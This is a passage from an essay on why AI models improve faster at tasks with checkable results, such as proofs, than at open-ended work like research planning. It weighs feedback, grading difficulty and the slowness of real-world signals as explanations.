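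Sutton made the same distinction in the interview before any of these proofs appeared. He said that mathematics, like planning, is mostly working out consequences, whereas the consequences of actions in the physical world have to be learned. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* extends the point to other sciences. Because physics relies on experiments to decide between theories that are equally possible on paper, the article expects fields to be harder to automate the more they depend on observation. It mentions an OpenAI researcher who used 400 million tokens without getting a realistic quantum theory of gravity. One failure at a problem that physicists haven't solved in decades doesn't prove much, but the predicted ordering of fields is plausible. Many of the other results came from theoretical computer science, which is just as deductive as mathematics.

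### Tasks that a program can check

If learning from results is what lets models go beyond their text, they should improve most where results are easy to get. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable results and its performance on open-ended ones. In late 2026, for example, models can settle conjectures that had been open for decades, but the best ones still fall short of the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees.

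The gap between models' skill at proofs and at research planning is growing, and a difference in feedback may explain why. A proof or a program can be checked reliably in seconds, but feedback on a research plan is a matter of opinion. The amount of text can't explain the growing gap, because the web probably contains far more essays, reports and plans than formal proofs. Missing senses can't explain it either, since planning a research project requires no more sight or touch than proving a theorem.

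The two kinds of task also differ in other ways that make the evidence harder to interpret. Open-ended work usually depends more on unstated context, such as what the client cares about. It is also harder to grade, and part of the gap could come from graders who disagree with one another or dislike anything that reads like AI. A better test would be to find a kind of open-ended work for which someone has recently built a reliable automatic check, and see whether models trained against that check improve faster at it than at similar work without one. Laboratories build simulated websites to train browsing agents, as Ng described, which suggests that developers expect this faster improvement.

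Silver and Sutton would extend feedback to open-ended work by measuring its effects in the world, such as a student's exam results or a patient's resting heart rate. These signals are slow. AlphaProof learned from 100 million of its own proofs. If a research project takes six months to succeed or fail, an organisation running 1,000 at a time would need 50,000 years to collect that many results. Simulations could supply some of the experience faster, if they are accurate enough. Otherwise, a model would have to learn far more from each result than current models do. How much it can learn depends on its inductive bias and on how much it already knows from text.
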